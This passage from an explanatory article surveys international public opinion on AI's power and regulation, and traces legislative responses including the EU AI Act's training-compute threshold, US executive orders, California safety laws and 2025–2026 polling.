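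The criticism of claims about AI's ability was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems and can do software jobs that take an expert hours, so people who call it powerful are no longer repeating advertising. These abilities do not prove that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Someone may correctly estimate a model's programming skill and still be wrong about whether people can control it, and no benchmark measures the probability of a catastrophe.

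### Other countries

Belief in AI's power does not produce alarm everywhere. According to Stanford HAI, more than 80% of people in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand expect AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, yet these countries are among the most optimistic about it. People in North America and Europe are generally less excited and more nervous.

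Trust in government varies in a similar way. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey, compared with 54% on average, 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. People who trust their government may feel able to welcome a powerful technology. But the answers also reflect how freely people criticise the authorities, and people in countries where incomes are rising quickly may be more hopeful about technology in general.

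Despite their lack of trust, more Americans feared that federal rules on AI would not go far enough (41%) than that they would go too far (27%), and the same was true in every state. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

### What legislators did

The European Union has the broadest AI law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so public alarm about chatbots cannot have prompted it. Chatbots did change the law while legislators were debating it, and the final version of 2024 places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators had no agreed measure of ability, so they used the amount of computing in a model's training instead. A model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train counts as a possible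 risk to society unless its developer can show otherwise.

President Biden used a similar threshold, 10²⁶ calculations, in an October 2023 order that made developers report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest models in 2024, objecting that focusing on size could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That vote matched public opinion, though governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had also lobbied against the ban.

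By autumn 2026, federal policy did not match what most Americans told pollsters they wanted. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Trump was resisting a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage, and that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI had risen from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

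Politicians could ignore such majorities partly because the public agreed more on the need for rules than on their content. In a poll of registered voters by Fox News (2026), 51% wanted the United States to coordinate its regulation with other countries and 49% preferred it to act alone, with about six in ten Democrats on one side and six in ten Republicans on the other. Neither party stood to gain much from the issue either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The building of data centres did become prominent in major races before the 2026 midterm elections, but voters could oppose it without any view on how intelligent the machines were.
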